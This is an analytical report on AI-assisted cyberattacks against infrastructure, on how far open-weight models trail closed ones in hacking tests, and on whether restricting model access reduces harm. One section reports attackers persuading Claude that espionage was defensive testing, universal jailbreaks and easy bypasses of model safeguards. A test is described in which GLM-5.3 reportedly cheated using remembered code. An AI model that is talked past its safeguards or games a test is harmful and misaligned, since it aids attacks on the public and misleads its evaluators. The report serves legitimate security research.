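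AI's role is much clearer in espionage. Sabin reports that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used an AI tool called ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The security company CrowdStrike found that the group had automated much of the work with AI agents. Google researchers found that another China-linked group once got deep inside a network in about 15 minutes.

The FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX on 13 November. It found that the tool lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. In one case, attackers who compromised customers of an online backup service gained access to more than 2,250 downstream accounts. If attackers deleted the backups, a later outage could last much longer, though the access alone doesn't stop a service.

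### What the trend counts show

The most useful long-term count is of extortion incidents, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand money. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. It found about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate that would bring the year's total to about 10,000.

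That would be a 41 percent increase in one year, compared with an average of about 36 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. The difference is small, and better detection or a few very active gangs could explain it. Charl van der Walt, who leads the company's security research, said that not all of the incidents involved AI and that none his team analysed was fully automated and run by AI. The numbers were already growing rapidly before AI tools were common, and that growth has accelerated slightly at most since.

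The number of active groups also rose, from 33 in 2020 to 114 in 2025. The average number of incidents per group rose from about 45 to 62, so most of the growth in incidents came from new groups rather than from more attacks by each group. If AI let each criminal handle many more targets, the average per group should rise sharply. But the groups differ in size, and Orange's count doesn't measure how much damage each incident did or how long it lasted.

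LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* reports that Britain's NCSC handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, a number its head, Richard Horne, described as "fairly steady". One country's count of serious incidents isn't directly comparable with a company's count of extortion, but together they are consistent with smaller attacks increasing faster than large ones.

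Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, attributes this pattern to the low cost of AI agents. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only simple automated scans. Attackers can now afford to have agents closely examine a small organisation's old websites and unusual software, so being small or obscure gives less protection.

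### Larger attacks without full autonomy

Robert Lee heads Dragos, the company that tested OpenAI's models in a mock power plant, and he doesn't fully agree with either side. In the Financial Times analysis, he said the threat was less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. He thinks scenarios in which AI acts entirely by itself distract from the attacks people are already carrying out. But he considers it safe to predict that attacks on operational technology will kill people.

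Lee reasons that hackers could feed a model everything they learned from earlier operations, such as the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, and use it to prepare larger ones. He also believes that criminals now have access to abilities once limited to intelligence services. His company sells protection against such attacks, and he doesn't estimate how many people might die or how soon. One attack on a hospital or chemical plant could kill several people without spreading, so deaths would not necessarily mean a catastrophe on the scale of a $100 billion blackout.

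Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, describes how a very large attack could happen without coordination. His reasonable worst case is an accident in which an attack with an AI component escapes its creators' control and spreads like a more powerful version of NotPetya or WannaCry, which infected computers in more than 150 countries in 2017. Ambulances would turn back and shops could not take payments. The attackers would not have to manage each victim separately, so the organisational obstacle GovAI identified would matter much less. They would have little control over where the software went, which could deter a state but not a reckless criminal.

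Martin's scenario is easier to believe than a planned national blackout because a similar attack, NotPetya, has already happened without AI. It is less clear that the damage would reach $100 billion. That is ten times the White House estimate of NotPetya's damage, and self-spreading software usually disrupts ordinary computers more easily than physical equipment.

### When many small attacks add up to a large one

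A hundred $1 billion attacks cost the same as one $100 billion attack. At GovAI's rate of about $143 per person per day without power, each smaller attack would cut power to 1 million people for a week. If the smaller attacks happened years apart, a country would probably cope with them much better than with a single attack that cut power to 100 million people for a week, because unaffected areas could send crews and equipment, and operators could learn from each attack.

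This advantage disappears when too many attacks happen at once. Suppose a country has enough specialist crews to restore 10 such areas a week. If attackers hit 100 areas on the same day, the crews would restore the first 10 after one week and the last 10 after ten weeks. With *n* areas hit at once and crews able to restore *c* areas a week, where *n* is a multiple of *c*:

average outage in weeks = (n ÷ c + 1) ÷ 2

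| Areas hit (invented) | Average outage if hit at once | Cost if hit at once | Cost if attacks are spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 week | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 20 | 1.5 weeks | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 50 | 3 weeks | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| 100 | 5.5 weeks | $550 billion | $100 billion |

The attackers in the first and last rows use the same method at every site. The cost per area is 5.5 times as high in the last row only because most areas have to wait for repairs. The calculation assumes a constant cost per person-day, although it could rise as fuel and drinking water ran out, or fall if crews restored hospitals and city centres first.

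Attackers wouldn't need to strike on the same day. If 12 areas lost power each week and crews could restore only 10, the backlog would grow by two a week and reach 104 areas after a year. At nine a week, the crews would keep up. Bahrami and colleagues therefore propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Attacks could increase moderately for years and do little extra damage, then suddenly do much more once they outpaced repairs. Without better data on recovery times, nobody can say what rate of attack would cause this in a real country.

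Shared vendors make it more likely that many attacks will happen at once. Suppose each of 100 utilities has a 1 percent chance per year of suffering a $1 billion attack. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the utilities use different systems and the risks are independent, the chance of five or more attacks in the same year is about 0.3 percent. If they all use one vendor's software and the only danger is a flaw in it, there is a 1 percent chance per year that attackers hit all 100 together and cause $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is still $1 billion a year, not counting any added harm from delays in repair.

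An expected-harm model that treats every attack as independent will leave out much of the danger from shared software. The legal thresholds in California and New York count only single incidents, so a court might have to decide whether 100 break-ins through the same flaw are one incident or 100.

AI could help attackers hit many utilities at once, even if the utilities use different vendors. In the past, attackers who learned to disrupt one type of controller had to do much of the work again for another. The August advisory covers five series of Siemens controllers, and the agencies describe attackers using AI to revise their code quickly. If a model can adapt an attack to unfamiliar equipment with little work, using varied equipment will protect utilities less. This is the best reason to think that a growing number of small attacks could eventually make a catastrophic one more likely.

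### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded how attackers used AI. In the August advisory, the agencies ask victims for the type of activity, the number of people affected and the type of equipment used, but not about AI. Many victims couldn't answer anyway, because a script works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI companies may know more. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes a standard format for them to report attacks by AI agents, and an organisation for model and cloud providers to share warnings. This reporting would miss attackers who run a model on their own computers, so investigators would also need to examine the attackers' servers, as the FBI describes doing with ARTEX.

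If AI mainly adds small attacks, incident reports should show more AI-assisted incidents each year, while the worst outages stay about as long and as widespread as before. Longer outages, or more operators failing together, would support the view that AI makes a catastrophic attack likelier. Incident reports would still reveal little about the tools states are saving for a war. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, points out that outsiders see only the tools states use.

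Tests could fill part of that gap. In the UK's simulated networks, models have completed long attacks when nobody was defending. A harder test would put engineers in the control room of a simulated plant, let them switch to manual operation, and measure how long the service stayed off. Testers could then run the same attack on several plants at once, each with different equipment, to see whether a model can coordinate an attack or only repeat it.

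The dispute also depends on how many targets one person can handle with AI. Vapor Panda targeted 200 organisations in 11 days, but working out how many each person handled would require knowing how many people took part and how far they got at each target. One operator might be able to scan 10,000 systems, break into 100 and shut down equipment at two. If AI increases only the number of scans and break-ins, it will lead to many more thefts but few more blackouts. If it raises the number of shutdowns from two to 50, a small team could attempt an attack that now seems to require a leading state's hacking organisation.

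## Does restricting access to models reduce the damage?

Developers and the US government have responded to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks by limiting who can use the most capable models. They argue that the delay lets vetted organisations find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them too. This works only if attackers can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, vetting and safeguards keep them from using the restricted one, and defenders install the fixes before the delay ends.

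Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to build working attacks on software flaws. In 2026 the delay for that ability was about five months. That is a long time for updating a web browser, which can update itself in days, but a short time for updating industrial equipment.

Delaying access to a model only postpones the harm unless defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anterola and colleagues' figures imply that public access to Mythos Preview would have added about $12 billion a year to the harm from GPT-5.5. At that rate, keeping the model from every attacker for five months would avert about $5 billion. Without fixes, the harm would start at the same yearly rate once attackers had an equivalent model. The $12 billion is very uncertain, but the same reasoning applies to any figure.

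### How soon attackers get an equivalent

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated corporate network as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

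The table shows the gap on each test and adds a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Anthropic tested. The closed models are all versions of Claude.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
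| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Attacks on Chrome's V8 | Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

AISI's headline range leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on the simulated network. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats results on them as weaker evidence than results on the short tasks. US government testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

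AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models didn't match it at first. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI and AISI tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated network, which no model had completed before April.

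GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Its developer, Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, withheld the parameters for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on V8 flaws, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. But 50 in 410 is about 5 in 41, a quarter of the July average for the leading closed models, if Anthropic and CAISI counted successes in the same way. Attackers had therefore gained roughly the capability that Anthropic withheld in April, while the best closed models had moved well ahead.

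Tests of longer attacks suggest a wider gap between open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress about eight months earlier in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also reports a separate test in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined, so the model may do worse on software it has never seen, such as the private code inside a pump controller.

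These results test Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight one took less than three months, sooner than forecast, and the claim about "many" companies could still come true by June 2027. Alex Stamos's April forecast of about six months came closer. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models of this kind "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers see open-weight rivals as dangerous, but outsiders can try to check its V8 scores.

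Another delay has already begun, between the newest models and open-weight models with comparable abilities. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, that lag would end between January and March.

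### Leaks, deception and escapes

The forum users who got into Mythos Preview on its first day showed that outsiders can get past the controls, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. The Next Web describes the details of the incident as unclear, and no public report appears to connect the group with an attack on infrastructure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work, so it is unknown whether vetted access meets their 1.5 percent exposure target.

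Attackers can also lie about what they are doing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work against about thirty organisations, though only a few break-ins succeeded. The group used a commercial coding product, so restricting a more capable model to vetted partners would not have stopped it.

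Safeguards on public models are uneven. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a determined attacker would try more than simple ones.

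Limiting customers' access also does not prevent accidents at the developer itself. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it wrongly believed was isolated. They conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how companies deploy and contain their models. A government that checked only the terms of public release would have missed that failure.

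### Whether defenders finish in time

By June, Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Published figures are mostly counts of flaws found, and none appears to show how many patches for AI-found flaws have been installed in industrial equipment.

Mozilla shows how fast patching can be. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that 18 Firefox security fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users in a release. Large organisations typically take many weeks or months to fix their software. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and users only have to restart the browser to install them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla completed 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days with Mythos, though the number of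 fixes doesn't show how much safer the browser became.

Publishing a fix also makes anyone who hasn't installed it easier to attack, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In one test described by Kumari, researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. This cost about $20 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Operators therefore have less time to install a fix than they would if attackers had to do this work by hand.

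Industrial operators can't fix flaws as quickly as Mozilla. They may have to stop a pump or generator to update its controller, and they first need to test that the update won't make the equipment unsafe. Much of the equipment also stays in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it, as most of the refrigeration controllers in the French supermarket attack had. A longer delay would have helped the supermarkets only if they had used it to disconnect or replace the controllers.

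A simple calculation shows how much the speed of installation matters. Suppose half of the systems that still need an update install it in each period of *m* months. After a delay of *d* months:

share still exposed = 0.5^(d ÷ m)

| Invented group of systems | Time for half the remainder to update | Still exposed after 5 months | Still exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 1 week | Almost none | Almost none |
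| Office servers | 2 months | 18% | 3% |
| Industrial controllers | 18 months | 82% | 68% |
| Controllers with no update available | Never | 100% | 100% |

Restricting access for ten months instead of five would still leave two-thirds of the industrial controllers exposed. If operators installed updates three times as fast, updating half of the remaining controllers every six months, 56 percent would still be exposed after five months. In this example, faster updates would protect more controllers than another five months of restricted access.

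Many attacks don't need an undiscovered flaw. Marcus Hutchins told the Financial Times that criminals won't spend money on zero-day attacks when they can get in by tricking someone into giving up a password, according to Adevărul. The attackers who probed Siemens controllers in August relied on default passwords and known flaws. Restricting the best models does little to stop such attacks, and wider access might help a small utility find its own exposed equipment.

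### When the repair causes the outage

Hurried fixes carry their own risks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys reported in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age*. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company tests security by attacking systems, says in the same article that emergency fixes often go into core infrastructure within hours, without full testing.

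US officials have connected this haste with the failures that month. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching sometimes caused "short-term disruption", and *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him denying that the country was under "systemic attack". The NSA outage is the clearest case. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed the patches, though JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. According to Mother Jones, the Federal Aviation Administration blamed the air traffic problem on excess data from routers in Texas and Arkansas, without giving an underlying cause.

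An operator therefore has to weigh the risk of an outage from a faulty update against the risk of one from an attack. Suppose an untested update has a 1 percent chance of cutting off a utility's 1 million customers for a day. The expected loss is 10,000 person-days. Testing for a month removes that risk but leaves the utility open to an attack that would cut everyone off for a week, a loss of 7 million person-days. Waiting is better if the chance of such an attack during the month is below about 0.14 percent.

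For most flaws, waiting a month to patch is probably less risky than patching immediately. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363, or 1.4 percent, were known to have been exploited anywhere. Even if each of those had a one-in-ten chance of being used against a given utility in a given month, the risk from an average flaw would be only 0.14 percent. The risk is much higher for a flaw that attackers are already using against the same equipment. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours makes sense for such flaws on systems exposed to the internet, but applying it to every industrial controller could cause more outages than it prevents.

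Restricting access to models could help by giving operators time to test fixes. It helps less if software companies release many fixes at once, because operators then have to choose between rushing the tests and leaving known flaws unpatched.

### Two months with an unrestricted equivalent

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm.

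Lambert reconsidered his argument on 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of serious flaws that security staff called "Black October". The flaws affected GitLab, a service for storing and building software, and PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. Reaching a power station's controls would take many more steps.

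The weeks after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet because the model was never very dangerous, or because defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. Mozilla alone had used it to fix 271 flaws. An open-weight release in April would have given attackers a chance to find those flaws before they were fixed. Two months is also a short test for infrastructure, since attackers may spend longer than that preparing inside a network before they disrupt anything.

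### Operators and allies without the best tools

Restricting access also keeps the best tools from defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that this lack of access is becoming a national-security problem for most countries. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models, and the June directive showed that the US government can cut off allies within days. Attackers can still use open-weight models, or closed ones under false pretences. An allied country could face attacks aided by models nearly as good as the best, while its own utilities couldn't use the best ones for defence.

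How much those utilities lose without access depends on the work they would use the model for. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much of it, including sorting through logs, checking code and deciding which fixes to install first, doesn't need the most capable model, and that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A water company with default passwords would gain more from changing them than from access to Mythos 5. A European company that makes controllers would lose more, because it needs to find unknown flaws before someone else does. Excluded operators also benefit when a vendor with access fixes its product, although that doesn't help them find mistakes in how they set up their own networks.

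Open-weight models offer a partial substitute for the best closed models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run capable models on its own computers for sensitive government and infrastructure work. They call this a floor, since such models would still trail the best closed ones. In July, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and those limits might spread to allies. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

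In the longer term, restricting access to AI models may encourage allies to build their own, as the history of satellite navigation suggests. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If allies respond to AI restrictions in the same way, more of the world's capable models will eventually be outside American control, and later restrictions will achieve less.

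One argument against wider access is that it means more leaks. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If 100,000 organisations had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak per year, there would be about ten leaks a year on average. Vetting alone can't make access safe at that scale, so a developer would also have to limit what each account can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in August. The same limits would make it easier to give allied operators access.

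### Audits, repair rates and traced attacks

Independent auditors could measure how often vetting fails by reviewing access records and applying under false identities, with the developer's permission. They would need to look for near misses as well as leaks, because even if the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's programme went a year without a leak, the underlying average could still be as high as three a year, at the 95 percent confidence level.

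Researchers could test whether access speeds up repairs by comparing organisations that got Mythos Preview in April with those that got it in June. If the model helps, the time from finding a flaw to installing its fix should fall first in the April group and about two months later in the June group. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake a general improvement in patching for an effect of the programme. For industrial equipment, they would have to count updated controllers rather than published fixes.

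Investigators also need to record whether attackers used a restricted model, a public closed model or an open-weight one, because developers' records would undercount attacks that used open-weight models. Tighter access could prevent a lot of harm if attackers mostly rely on closed models, but if they mostly use open-weight models and stolen passwords, money spent on replacing old controllers would probably prevent more.
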